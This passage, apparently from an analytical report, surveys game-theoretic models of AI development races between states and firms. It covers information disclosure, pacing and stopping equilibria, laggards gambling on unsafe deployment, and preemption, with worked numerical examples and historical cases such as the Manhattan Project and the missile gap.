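The public-information case has no simple formula when luck plays a part, so they solved it by computer. At µ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, public information is safer than private when m is below 6 and more dangerous when m is above 6. At those values of µ and e, the Armstrong formulas give a risk of 49 percent with either public or private information, so any difference at lower m is due to luck. When m is 6, a lead of 0.1 in performance wins 65 percent of the time, which does not seem extremely decisive.

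The ranking changes because a little luck reduces the danger more under public information than under private information. Under public information, most of the danger comes from racers who know they are nearly level. Small cuts in safety strongly affect their odds of winning, but a little luck makes those cuts much less useful, so both racers quickly become more careful. Under private information, the winner and loser usually differ widely in capability, so a little luck barely changes their odds, and weak racers keep cutting safety until m is quite low.

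The crossover at m = 6 applies to a single pair of values for µ and e. The Armstrong formulas show that the ranking can go either way when luck plays no part, so a modeller cannot assume the same crossover in another race. The direction of the effect is safer to use than the exact crossover value.

Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that states should disclose capabilities early in a technology's development, when m is low, and that private knowledge is safer near the end. This advice would be difficult to follow, because rivals who have spent years watching each other's progress will have a good idea of who is ahead when disclosure stops. They may also be closest in capability at that point.

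### If the loser can also cause the disaster

So far only the winner's system has been dangerous. But a race may involve many tests, and the side that eventually loses runs some of them. In December 1957, for instance, the United States failed in an attempt to launch a satellite, two months after the Soviet Union had succeeded. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore let the chance of avoiding disaster be

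γ × the winner's safety + (1 − γ) × the loser's safety,

where γ is between 0.5 and 1. The basic model has γ = 1. Under no information, the safety that each state chooses is now multiplied by γ + (1 − γ)(1 − e).

| Winner's share γ | Disaster risk, e = 1 | Disaster risk, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 62.5% | 12.5% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 25% |

These figures assume µ = 1 and no luck. The race becomes more dangerous as the loser's share grows, because each state's precautions partly protect a success that may belong to its rival. At e = 1 a state places no value on its rival's success, so it ignores that part of the benefit. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare this to air pollution. They argue that states have cut sulphur emissions much more than nitrogen oxides since 1985 because a state keeps more of the benefit from cutting sulphur.

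When states know their own capability, giving the loser's choices more weight also raises the risk directly, because the loser is usually the weaker side and the weaker side usually takes fewer precautions. In simulations with µ = 1.44, e = 0.9 and m = 5 or 10, the risk rose steadily with the loser's share under all three information conditions.

Polborn's model also lets losers cause the disaster, but in it extra racers can make everyone more careful. The two models differ in how they combine the racers' choices. Emery-Xu and colleagues take a weighted average, so one racer's care makes up for another's neglect. In Polborn's model, the most reckless racer determines how great the danger is. A modeller who expects losing projects to be dangerous has to choose between these assumptions before working out the effect of adding racers.

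### When knowing the gap does not help

In these models, a gap that the racers know about makes the race less intense because the laggard sees little point in chasing. This may not hold if losing would be very bad and the laggard has a risky shortcut. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe model states that can deploy a technology before they have learned how to make it safe. They find that a laggard holds back until it catches up if the rivals are only moderately hostile or if the laggard is not very capable. Emery-Xu and colleagues say that when enmity is high, a wider gap in that model makes the race more dangerous.

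This conflicts with the table of known gaps, where a wide gap lowers the risk even though e is already at its maximum. In the Emery-Xu model, a state gains at most one unit of performance by dropping every precaution, so a laggard that is far enough behind cannot catch up by being careless. If skipping safety work could save a laggard years, a known gap may not be reassuring.

Racers may also be unsure how a rival thinks, even when they can see exactly what it has built, so publishing test scores would not remove this doubt. In Fudenberg and Koh's stopping model, observing a rival's moves late can prolong a race, in some cases forever. Doubt about whether the rival is rational is more harmful, because it can make the firms race until disaster in every equilibrium. Changing what they expect of each other would then not prevent the disaster.

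### The German bomb that nobody was building

The best-documented case of a misjudged rival is the Manhattan Project. In June 1942 Arthur Compton warned that German atomic bombs might fall on the United States in 1943, a year before American bombs would be ready. He had no intelligence about the German project and assumed the Germans knew what the Americans knew. Ord (2022) calculates in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that the United States spent over a hundred times as much in the last three years of its wartime programme as in the first three.

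In 1942 the Germans, by contrast, decided not to pursue a bomb. They judged that it would take more effort than the country could spare, and thought it very unlikely that the Americans or anyone else would succeed. They kept a modest research programme on reactors. Ord, who relies heavily on the historian Richard Rhodes, finds that the Germans probably never considered the fast-neutron design that a uranium bomb requires.

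Neither the Americans nor the Germans knew how far the other had got towards an atomic bomb, and they drew opposite conclusions. The Americans assumed their rival was at least as good as they were and sped up. The Germans assumed no rival could build one and relaxed. In models with private information, by contrast, a racer doesn't know its rival's capability but does know the possible levels and how likely each is, so its guesses are right on average. The Americans and Germans both guessed wrong, and the models can't be used to predict which way a racer will err.

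The Allies learned only slowly that Germany had no bomb, and the knowledge did little to change their own project. British intelligence had concluded by the end of 1943 that the German project was making no progress. Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he could not accept this as final while other possibilities remained. In November 1944 Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of an Allied mission searching captured laboratories, concluded that Germany had no bomb. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left Los Alamos, but the others carried on and tested a bomb in July 1945, after Germany had surrendered.

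In the models, a state that discovers it is far ahead becomes more careful. The United States did not slow down, but its case is a poor test of that prediction because it was still at war with Japan, and by late 1944 the Manhattan Project had a new purpose, a huge workforce and most of its factories. We can't tell whether the same news in 1942 would have slowed the work. The case does show that people who think a mistake would be fatal need very strong evidence before they believe they have no rival.

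### A disclosure that the Soviet Union did not believe

In November 1969 Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, and the country destroyed its stocks. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Soviet officials apparently believed that the Americans were ahead in genetics and would cheat on the convention too. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, Soviet biologists also said fear of the Americans catching up had led them to put performance before safety.

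In the models, information is public when every racer knows the facts and knows that the others know them. The United States had disclosed the truth, but disclosure alone does not meet this standard, because a rival that disbelieves an announcement knows roughly what it knew before. The convention gave the Soviet Union no means of checking.

The case is weaker evidence about motives. People running a secret and illegal programme had good reason to say that the other side was doing the same, whether or not they believed it. The Soviet military might also have wanted the weapons regardless. The case also doesn't show how Soviet safety practice would have changed if the Soviets had believed a disclosure from the other side.

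### The missile gap

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile gap of the late 1950s as their main example of private information. They suggest that Khrushchev was trying to create a race with public information when he boasted. Because he offered no proof, the United States remained uncertain and feared it was the weaker side.

This reading depends on the United States being unsure. If American leaders had fully believed the Air Force's forecast of a large Soviet lead, they would have thought themselves far behind in a race with public information. In the model, that should have calmed them, so the episode would count against the model. But American officials were divided. In the WGBH interview *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, McNamara, who became Secretary of Defense in 1961, said that the Air Force had made its estimate in good faith but misread the data. His own view agreed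 with the CIA's. Reading the episode as a case of uncertainty is therefore plausible, but the model did not require that reading in advance.

The events that followed fit the model badly. In October 1961, after learning that it was far ahead, the United States let the Soviet Union know. The United States still went on building missiles, and in 1962 the Soviet Union placed shorter-range ones in Cuba. The Soviet response looks more like that of the desperate laggard in *Safety Not Guaranteed* than that of a laggard that sees no point in racing. But this was mainly a buildup, not a technology race, and nobody recorded a safety level s. Berlin and Cuba were also separate sources of conflict. The missile gap is therefore better evidence about how racers misjudge each other than about how careful they are.

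### Four cases that fit

The missile race is one of four episodes that Emery-Xu and colleagues discuss, each with a different combination of gap (small or large) and information (private or public).

| | Small gap with the leader | Large gap with the leader |
|---|---|---|
| **Private** | South Africa's nuclear programme: low risk | Missile race: high risk |
| **Public** | Space race: high risk | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

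The space race is the most persuasive of the four. Before Sputnik's launch in October 1957, the United States underestimated the Soviet satellite programme, and President Eisenhower gave speed a low priority. The launch showed everyone that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead. The United States then revived its delayed Vanguard project and had a satellite in orbit four months after Sputnik.

The treaty also fits, since countries such as Argentina and Brazil could have built nuclear weapons but decided not to try to catch up with states that were visibly far ahead. However, members also received civilian nuclear technology and risked retaliation if they cheated, and either might explain their restraint. North Korea did try to catch up, which is attributed to high enmity.

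The South African example is harder to accept. South Africa built its first bomb in secret in 1979 and had six by 1990, and no rival raced against it. Emery-Xu and colleagues count this as a small capability gap, although the capable leaders in this case are the two superpowers, whose arsenals were vastly larger. South Africa's neighbours may have stayed out because they lacked the means.

Four chosen cases can illustrate a model but not test it. A fair test would also need cases in which states underestimated a rival. For example, the United States once expected the Soviet Union to take about a decade to build an atomic bomb, but the Soviets took four years. Such mistakes are easier to overlook because they do not produce crash programmes.

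### Choosing an information condition for AI

The leading AI companies sell models that anyone can test, so each company has a fair idea of where the others stood a few months ago but knows much less about what they are training now. Since the lead changes hands so often, the American companies are nearly tied and all know it, which is the most dangerous situation in the arms-race models. The gap between American and Chinese developers is wider and also fairly well known. A modeller could reasonably assume that rivals know the capabilities of AI models on sale but not of those still inside the laboratories, and should then check whether the two cases lead to different advice about disclosure.

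Developers should also behave differently under the two conditions. Under private information, a developer's precautions depend on its own strength, so a rival's new release should not affect them. Under public information, a developer should cut its precautions when a rival catches up and restore them when it pulls ahead. If a company repeatedly shortens its safety tests soon after a rival draws level, the private-information model is probably wrong. A single rushed test is weak evidence, because the company may have learned from the rival's release that the technology was easier, or the prize larger, than it had thought.

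## Letting the racers respond over time: leaders, laggards and pacing

In most of the models described so far, each racer chooses only once. Real developers see each other's releases and can speed up, slow down, catch up or retaliate. If a company slows down and its rival does not follow, the company can speed up again, having lost only a few months of progress. A company that speeds up can expect its rivals to do the same. Both possibilities affect whether a company gains by slowing down.

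### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model from *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and can see each other's capability. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or society's preparedness, rises at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1. A disaster that ends both firms' profits can happen at any time, but only when the more capable firm is above the threshold. The hazard, or the rate at which disaster arrives, stays the same or rises as that firm gets further above the threshold.

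A firm with capability A₁ and a rival with capability A₂ earns profits at the rate exp(αA₁ − βA₂). Its own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. (These symbols are unrelated to the α and β in the model of Jensen and colleagues.)

Fudenberg and Koh compare two plans. Under the racing plan, both firms always go at full speed. Under the pacing plan, if the firms are level, they race up to the threshold and then rise with it at speed g. If they are already above the threshold, they pause until it reaches them, unless that would take too long. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up, while the leader decides when to start waiting for the laggard.

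### What pacing is worth

Suppose two level firms are exactly at the threshold, with α = 0.20, β = 0.10, g = 0.5 and a discount rate r of 0.15 a year. If both pace forever, their profits grow by 5 percent a year without any danger. Measured in years of current profit, pacing is worth

1/[r − g(α − β)] = 1/(0.15 − 0.05) = 10.

If both race, their profits grow by 10 percent a year until disaster ends them. With a hazard h that is the same at any distance above the threshold, racing is worth

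1/[r − (α − β) + h] = 1/(0.05 + h).

| Hazard h, per year | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Chance of disaster in ten years of racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 14.3 | 10 | 18% |
| 0.05 | 10 | 10 | 39% |
| 0.08 | 7.7 | 10 | 55% |
| 0.12 | 5.9 | 10 | 70% |

The firms break even at a hazard of 0.05. Below that, both prefer to race, even though disaster is certain if they race forever. They accept such a large risk because disaster costs them only their future profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to everyone else.

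### How responding changes the game

If each firm had to fix its speed forever, then at a hazard of 0.08, a firm that raced against a pacing rival would see its profits grow by 15 percent a year, so racing would be worth 1/(0.15 + 0.08 − 0.15) = 12.5. The pacing firm's profits would not grow, and it would face the same hazard because the danger depends on the more capable firm, so pacing would be worth only 1/(0.15 + 0.08) = 4.3.

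| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | 10, 10 | 4.3, 12.5 |
| Race | 12.5, 4.3 | 7.7, 7.7 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Now suppose a pacing firm notices within three months that its rival is racing, and races from then on.

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | 10, 10 | 7.5, 7.8 |
| Race | 7.8, 7.5 | 7.7, 7.7 |

The technology and profits are the same, but the game is now a stag hunt. A firm gains almost nothing by racing against a pacing rival and loses little by pacing against a racing one. It should pace if it thinks there is more than about an 8 percent chance that its rival will too. If it needs a year to respond, that threshold rises to about 26 percent, so anything that hides a rival's progress makes pacing harder. A modeller who uses a one-shot game for rivals who can watch each other will therefore tend to overstate how much they must trust each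 other to hold back.

### Three levels of risk

The hazard may rise with distance from the threshold, so Fudenberg and Koh summarise it in a single number, the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value as it has under the actual, changing hazard. Two cutoffs then determine which of the two plans are equilibria.

| Effective hazard | In the example | Equilibrium |
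|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.05 | Only racing |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.05 to 0.10 | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 0.10 | Only pacing |

The lower cutoff is the break-even point already calculated. A firm at the threshold can get at least the value of mutual racing by going at full speed, whatever its rival does. When mutual racing is worth more than pacing, neither firm will pace forever.

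The upper cutoff comes from the choice of a leader whose rival will race no matter what. If the leader stays at the threshold, it avoids the hazard until the rival catches up, but it gives up 1 − g units of capability a year, which reduces its profit growth by (1 − g)α. The leader does better by slowing down if the hazard it avoids is larger than (1 − g)α.

For example, suppose the leader is at the threshold, one year of full-speed progress ahead of its rival. It can pace for two years before the rival catches up. At a hazard of 0.08, pacing for those two years and then racing is worth 7.4 to the leader, compared with 7.7 for racing at once. At a hazard of 0.12, pacing first is worth 6.1, compared with 5.9. At the higher hazard, the leader therefore slows down even though its rival does not, so permanent racing by both firms is no longer an equilibrium.

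The distance between the cutoffs is (1 − g)β, so firms have a larger coordination problem when more of each firm's gain comes at its rival's expense. In this respect β resembles enmity e. If α were 0.40 and β were 0.30, pacing would still break even at 0.05, but racing would remain an equilibrium up to 0.20.

### Why firms may not choose the pace they both prefer

One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples shows why a firm between the cutoffs cannot bring about mutual pacing alone. A leader slows down until its rival catches up. If the rival then starts pacing too, the slowdown leads to lasting safety. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for a short safe period, and its payoff is 0.3396, which is 1.5 percent less than the 0.3448 it would get from racing at once. A leader that is sure its rival will keep racing therefore has no reason to slow down.

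In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh recount that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he replied. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed that this would be better, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Their answers fit the middle range of risk, where each firm wants to do what the other does. They are weak evidence, though, because an executive gives up nothing by supporting a pause that he does not expect to happen.

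Firms can also sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if either one stops pacing. If the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, this threat is credible because racing is an equilibrium. The threat can sustain pacing if and only if each firm values pacing at least as much as mutual racing. Above the upper cutoff, a leader would not carry out the threat, but it has enough reason to slow down without one.

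### When it is too late to pause

A pause in the pacing model does not remove the danger at once. A system that is already above the threshold stays dangerous until safety research catches up. In the example with a hazard of 0.08, suppose both firms are level and above the threshold. If they pause for T years and then pace, they can expect

4.35 + 5.65 × exp(−0.23T).

This is more than the 7.7 from racing only if T is below about 2.3 years. If safety research needs longer than that to catch up, the firms will race, even though they would have paced from the threshold. At a hazard of 0.12, they will wait up to 3.9 years. So firms that agree on the danger may still race because they started to worry too late.

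Faster safety research helps by reducing what firms give up when they pace. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall from 0.05 and 0.10 to 0.02 and 0.04, so a hazard of 0.05 now rules out permanent racing. In the Armstrong model, by contrast, firms can cancel a safety discovery by taking fewer precautions. Even very fast safety research (g close to 1) may not end the race if the hazard grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold. Racing can then remain an equilibrium because racing firms move away from the threshold very slowly.

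The outcome also depends on whether a firm that has stopped can start again. In the stopping model from *Racing to Ruin*, it cannot, and the hazard ends when both firms stop. Under the same profit formula, with α = 0.20 and β = 0.10, the firms would be best off if both stopped when the hazard reached 0.10. But if only one stopped, the other would keep going until the hazard reached 0.20. Since the firm that stopped could not punish its rival by restarting, both continue to 0.20. At that point, each knows that if it stops, its rival will too.

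In the pacing model, if the threshold barely moved, the cutoffs would also be close to 0.10 and 0.20, but firms could hold back anywhere between them because a firm that slows down can speed up again if its rival cheats. A modeller who treats every pause as permanent will therefore underestimate how early firms might show restraint.

Two assumptions make pacing look easier than it may be. The first is that safety research advances at rate g whatever the firms do. Some of that research may need access to the newest models, in which case pausing would slow it. The second is that the firms agree on where the threshold is. If one firm believed safety research was further along than its rival did, it would think it safe to continue, and the more worried rival would see it as racing.

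### When a laggard gambles

In the pacing model, only the more capable firm creates danger, so a laggard is harmless until it takes the lead. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, however, the laggard can try to win early by using technology it does not fully understand.

In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model, two states each have one of three levels of knowledge, and both states can see both levels. In each period, a state has a fixed chance of moving up a level. It can wait, deploy the most powerful AI it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker one that it understands better. A state at the top level can win without risk. At lower levels, the most powerful AI is more likely than the weaker one to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster. The payoffs are the usual ones with 1 subtracted from each, so e still measures enmity.

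A simplified example shows when a laggard should gamble. Suppose the only AI it can deploy has a 30 percent chance of winning and a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, and otherwise fails harmlessly. With e = 0.4, winning is worth 1, losing 0.6 and a disaster 0. If the laggard is sure to lose by waiting, it should deploy, because that is worth 0.30 × 1 + 0.60 × 0.6 = 0.66, compared with 0.6 for waiting. If it had caught up and had an even chance of winning safely, it should wait, because waiting would be worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.80 and deploying 0.30 × 1 + 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.78.

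A laggard with no hope of catching up gambles if

e × chance of winning > (1 − e) × chance of disaster.

With the odds above, the laggard gambles when e exceeds 0.25. If its chance of winning were only 5 percent, e would have to exceed 0.67. In the full model, waiting is more attractive because a laggard may catch up, so one whose technology is too weak never gambles, however much it hates losing.

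A laggard that catches up also learns to get the same performance from a safer design. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, a state runs an 11 percent risk of disaster if it deploys the most powerful version it can build, but only 1 percent if it deploys a version one level below that. Their results depend on enmity and on how well the laggard's technology works.

| Enmity and the laggard's technology | What the states do | More dangerous situation |
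|---|---|---|
| Very low enmity | Both wait until one has mastered the technology | Neither |
| Moderate enmity, or weak technology | The laggard waits, but deploys a safer version if it catches up | A level race |
| High enmity and fairly effective technology | The laggard gambles | A gap between the two |

When the laggard is likely to gamble, the leader may also deploy a riskier version, hoping to win before the laggard causes a disaster. This incentive is very different from the one in the Armstrong model, where a large lead lets the leader take full precautions.

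This makes it hard to say whether other countries should help a laggard. When enmity is high, helping the laggard catch up could make the race safer, but so could helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. Stafford and colleagues warn against basing a general policy on this result. Reducing enmity is a better aim, because in their model it never increases the risk. They also assume that the states settle on the safest available equilibrium, so a real race could be more dangerous.

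Small safety improvements can also encourage gambling. In an example with e = 0.3, if one state is ahead and the most powerful versions carry a risk above 20 percent, neither state deploys anything. If research lowers the risk to just below 17 percent, both deploy their most powerful versions at once, and the overall chance of disaster rises.

The closest evidence on laggards is a laboratory game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, in which participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often. Whether a lagging AI developer would do the same depends largely on what it thinks it would lose. A company that expects to match the leader within months has little reason to gamble on an unsafe system, but a state that expects the leader to disarm it has a strong reason to do so if its own system is good enough to have a chance.

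### When the disaster drops out of the decision

In the pacing model, permanent racing ends when the risk is high enough. David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that a worse disaster does not discourage a racer from deploying first.

Tan's model concerns the moment when either of two rivals could deploy AGI. Let V be the value of AGI, s the chance that it works safely, I the cost of deploying it and C the cost of disaster to each rival. If the loser gets none of the prize, then

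- going first is worth sV − (1 − s)C − I, and
- letting the rival go first is worth −(1 − s)C.

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − s)C, is the same in both cases, so it doesn't affect a racer's choice between them. Going first is better whenever sV is greater than I. The table shows the payoffs for V = 100, s = 0.5 and I = 10.

| Cost of disaster C | Going first | Letting the rival go first | Advantage of going first |
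|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 200 | −60 | −100 | 40 |
| 400 | −160 | −200 | 40 |

At C = 200, both rivals would prefer that nobody deployed AGI, an outcome worth 0 to each, but each would rather deploy first than let the other do so. Tan calls the range of V in which this happens the "suicide region". Here it runs from 20, where going first becomes better than going second, to 220, where deployment becomes worthwhile in itself. Doubling C raises the upper limit to 420, so a worse disaster widens the range in which racers deploy against their own interest.

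### What happens if a racer waits

The disaster cancels out only if waiting would not make it less likely. This holds only if the rival is certain to deploy and its system is no safer than the racer's own. The model never compares going first with an outcome in which both hold back.

Suppose instead that if one racer waits, the rival deploys with probability p, and otherwise nobody does. Going first now pays only if

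sV − I > (1 − p)(1 − s)C.

With the same numbers, the racer should go first only if p is above 60 percent at C = 200, 80 percent at C = 400, and 96 percent at C = 2,000. Unless p is exactly 1, a bad enough disaster (a large enough C) makes waiting the better choice.

Waiting can also help when the rival is certain to deploy, if the rival would deploy later and more safely. At C = 200, a racer should let its rival go first if the delay would raise the chance of a safe system from 0.5 to more than 0.7. Tan assumes that safety improves with research time, but compares the two racers at a single moment, when both would deploy equally safe systems.

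In the pacing model, a leader that slows down to the threshold makes the world safer until its rival catches up, and the rival may then slow down too. The leader's benefit from waiting therefore grows with the hazard. The laggard is closer to the position Tan describes, because its restraint does not reduce the danger while the leader is racing. Tan similarly contrasts that position with nuclear deterrence, where a state that does not strike first can expect to survive, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

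Another part of Tan's argument does not assume that the racers' systems are equally risky. Suppose a racer believes that its own system has a 50 percent chance of working safely and its rival's only 40 percent. At C = 200, this adds 0.1 × 200 = 20 to the advantage of going first, and at C = 400 it adds 40. The more a racer fears disaster, the more eager it is to deploy before a rival whose system it considers less safe. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. If two rivals each believe their own system is safer, both will hurry, although at most one can be right.

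The choice between the models depends on what the rival would do if the leader waited six months. The preemption model suits a final stage in which the rival has a finished system and will certainly deploy it. The pacing model suits an earlier stage, when developers can still see and respond to each other's speed. Tan also expects the danger to change near the end, when a laggard that learns its rival is about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system of its own, much as a capable laggard does in *Safety Not Guaranteed*.

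The two models also differ on how a serious accident short of catastrophe would affect the race. Tan expects little effect unless the accident leads to new rules that change what the winner or loser gets. In the pacing model, an accident could slow the race without new rules if it convinced developers that the hazard was higher than they had thought. In the earlier example, raising their estimate from 0.04 to 0.06 would make pacing possible, and raising it above 0.10 would rule out permanent racing. A lasting slowdown after an accident, with no change in the rules, would therefore count against the preemption model. Continued racing would do less to distinguish the models, because it would also fit the pacing model if the firms still thought the risk was low or still expected each other to race.

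## Making secrecy a choice: hiding progress, revealing it or sharing it

In the models so far, the modeller decides what rivals can see, but real developers partly decide this themselves. They can delay a release, play down or boast about a result, let in outside inspectors, or publish a discovery for anyone to use. A developer may hide progress to lengthen its lead, to avoid provoking a rival to work harder, or to avoid an attack. It may also hide a lack of progress so that rivals overestimate its strength.

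### Looking weaker than you are

In most theories of crisis bargaining, a strong state wants its rival to know its strength, because the rival will then concede more. Slantchev's *Feigning Weakness* adds that a strong state also has a reason to look weak, because a rival that underestimates it will be unprepared if bargaining fails and war follows.

In Slantchev's model, a state that rejects its opponent's demand can arm before the fighting starts. Suppose arming costs 0.10 of the prize and cuts a strong opponent's chance of winning from 80 to 50 percent, but a weak opponent's only from 30 to 25 percent. If the state thinks its opponent is strong with probability q, it expects to gain 0.30q + 0.05(1 − q) from arming, which exceeds the cost when q is above 20 percent. A strong opponent that keeps q below 20 percent therefore fights an unprepared enemy. Slantchev finds that strong states sometimes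 make the same modest demand a weak state would make. They accept less if the other side agrees so that it will be unprepared if it refuses.

His main case is the Korean War. In late November 1950 the American command in the Far East estimated that at most about 70,000 Chinese troops were in North Korea. China had secretly moved in more than 300,000, who hid from aircraft during the day. An open deployment might have deterred the American advance, but it would have exposed the troops to a much stronger air force.

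The same motive can arise in a technology race without fighting. In the earlier race with e = 1 and m = 10, one racer is 0.3 ahead. Suppose one of them makes the other believe they are level, and the deceived racer chooses 0.20, the safety level for a known tie.

| | Leader's payoff | Laggard's payoff | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both know the gap | 0.25 | 0.04 | 71% |
| Leader hides its lead | 0.29 | 0.05 | 66% |
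| Laggard pretends to be level | 0.18 | 0.01 | 81% |

The leader gains by hiding its lead, because a laggard that knows it is behind cuts its safety to 0.14. If the laggard pretends to be level, the leader cuts its own safety from 0.35 to 0.20, which leaves the laggard worse off. Khrushchev's boasts about missiles backfired in a similar way. The numerical example overstates what deception can achieve, because a rival that understands these incentives will not simply believe what it sees.

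### Bluffing, and hiding from attack

A bluff makes more sense when the stronger side might attack. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a small power that may have weapons of mass destruction and can refuse inspections. The doubt this creates partly replaces the weapons as a deterrent, so the small power has less reason to build them. But doubt also leads to serious mistakes. Iraq obstructed inspectors for years, and when the United States invaded in 2003, it did not find the stockpiles it expected.

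A government that is behind in AI could use doubt in the same way. It could let rivals wonder whether it has a secret project, rather than pay for one. The danger is that the rivals will race against a project that doesn't exist, as the United States did against the German bomb.

A state may also hide a real project so that nobody attacks it before it is finished. In *Known Unknowns*, Monteiro and Debs find that when everyone can see military investments, the threat of preventive war deters any investment large enough to shift the balance of power, and peace holds. If a state can hide its investments, it may be tempted to present its rivals with a finished weapon. Rivals that expect this may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is building one.

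For example, suppose a rival would lose 1 if a finished weapon took it by surprise, and 0.2 by striking first. It should strike once it thinks the chance of a hidden project is above 20 percent. Secrecy therefore protects a project only while suspicion stays low. A state with no project is just as likely to be attacked under the same suspicion if it cannot prove that it has none.

### Why rivals keep each other guessing

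*Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori, 2008) explains how uncertainty can arise between states that start with no secrets. In its models, two states invest in military capacity and then bargain, and they fight if bargaining fails. Meirowitz and Sartori find that each state has an incentive to keep the other uncertain about its exact capacity, even though this creates a risk of war.

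In a small example (not from the paper), State A secretly decides whether to buy extra arms for 0.10. State B then offers A either 0.6 or 0.3 of a disputed prize worth 1. A accepts either offer if it is unarmed, but if it is armed, it rejects the low offer and fights, which leaves A with 0.5 and B with 0.2.

- If B is sure that A has armed, B offers 0.6. But then A could have saved the 0.10 by not arming.
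- If B is sure that A has not armed, B offers 0.3. But then A would have done better to arm and fight, which is worth 0.40 after paying for the arms.

If B could predict A's choice, A would therefore do better to choose differently. In equilibrium, A arms 60 percent of the time and B makes the high offer half the time, so they go to war 30 percent of the time. An AI company faces a similar problem when it decides how much computing power to put into an unannounced training run. If rivals could predict the amount exactly, the company might gain by choosing a different one.

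In this example, though, A would be better off if B could see its arms. A would then arm, B would offer 0.6, and A would get 0.50 instead of 0.45. So the example explains why uncertainty persists when investments are hard to see, but not why a state would refuse inspections. A state would need another reason to do that, such as wanting to surprise an enemy or hide a weakness.

### Racing in secret behind an agreed pace

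Keeping a lead is the most important motive for agreements to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh study this motive by adding a deployment lag, L, to their pacing model. A new capability earns the firm no profit and adds no danger until the firm deploys it.

Suppose each firm will race permanently once it sees the other racing. Both firms then move at full speed, so the cheat keeps its head start of L × (1 − g) and earns higher profits for as long as no disaster occurs. The firms therefore keep pacing only if L is no longer than a limit, L*, at which cheating and pacing are worth the same.

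With the numbers from the previous section (α = 0.20, β = 0.10, g = 0.5, r = 0.15), pacing is worth 10 years of current profit. With a constant hazard h above the safety threshold, cheating is worth

[1 − exp(−hL)]/h + exp(−hL)/(0.05 + h).

The first part is what the cheat earns while its rival still paces, and the rest is what it earns after the rival starts racing. Setting the total equal to 10 gives

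exp(−hL*) = (1 − 10h)(1 + 20h).

At h = 0.08 the right-hand side is 0.52, so L* is 8.2 years. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for a market in which each firm gains more at the other's expense.

| Hazard h, per year | Longest lag, α = 0.20 and β = 0.10 | Longest lag, α = 0.40 and β = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.050 | None | None |
| 0.055 | 1.0 year | 4 months |
| 0.060 | 2.1 years | 8 months |
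| 0.080 | 8.2 years | 2.0 years |
| 0.100 | Any | 3.3 years |

Below the lower cutoff of (1 − g)(α − β), which is 0.05 in both columns, no lag is short enough to make pacing possible, because the firms prefer racing. At or above the upper cutoff of (1 − g)α, pacing is possible at any lag. A short lag makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it, because both firms racing is an equilibrium at every lag in this version of the model.

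A lag of a few months does fairly little harm in this example. A six-month lag raises the lowest hazard at which firms can sustain pacing from 0.050 to about 0.053 in the first market and 0.058 in the second. The result would be less reassuring if a year of full-speed progress were worth much more than these values of α assume, as it might be once AI does most AI research.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress. A firm that does so gives up the chance to cheat, but it also removes its rival's main reason to doubt it. They suggest using an outside evaluator that works inside the company, such as METR, which tests AI systems.

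### Letting a rival see that you have stopped

Unlike in the pacing model, where the lag hides racing, the lag in the stopping model hides the fact that a firm has stopped. That firm wants its rival to know immediately, because the rival will then stop too. Until the rival finds out, it pulls ahead and the danger continues.

Fudenberg and Koh assume that the news arrives after a random delay. Once the hazard h is above α, each firm would stop if it knew the other had. Even so, both firms racing until disaster is an equilibrium if the average delay is longer than

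(h − α + β)/(rα).

With α = 0.20, β = 0.10, r = 0.15 and h = 0.25, the threshold delay is 0.15/0.03, or five years. With a shorter delay, every equilibrium ends with both firms stopping. When the delay is short, they overshoot the point at which they should have stopped by an amount roughly proportional to the delay.

Five years is a long time for a firm not to notice that its rival has shut down, so slow news alone seems unlikely to cause endless racing. The result changes when each firm suspects that its rival might be irrational and never stop. The race can then end in two ways, and faster news affects them differently.

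The firms can agree to stop on the same date. A firm can break this agreement by racing until it sees that its rival has stopped, and it loses little by doing so when news travels fast, because the wait is short. Alternatively, one firm can stop first and hope the other follows. This is safer when news travels fast, because a rational rival will follow sooner.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, each firm can think there is only about an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational. (So little trust can be enough because the hazard is extreme, at 1 per year, which means a 63 percent chance of disaster in a year of racing.)

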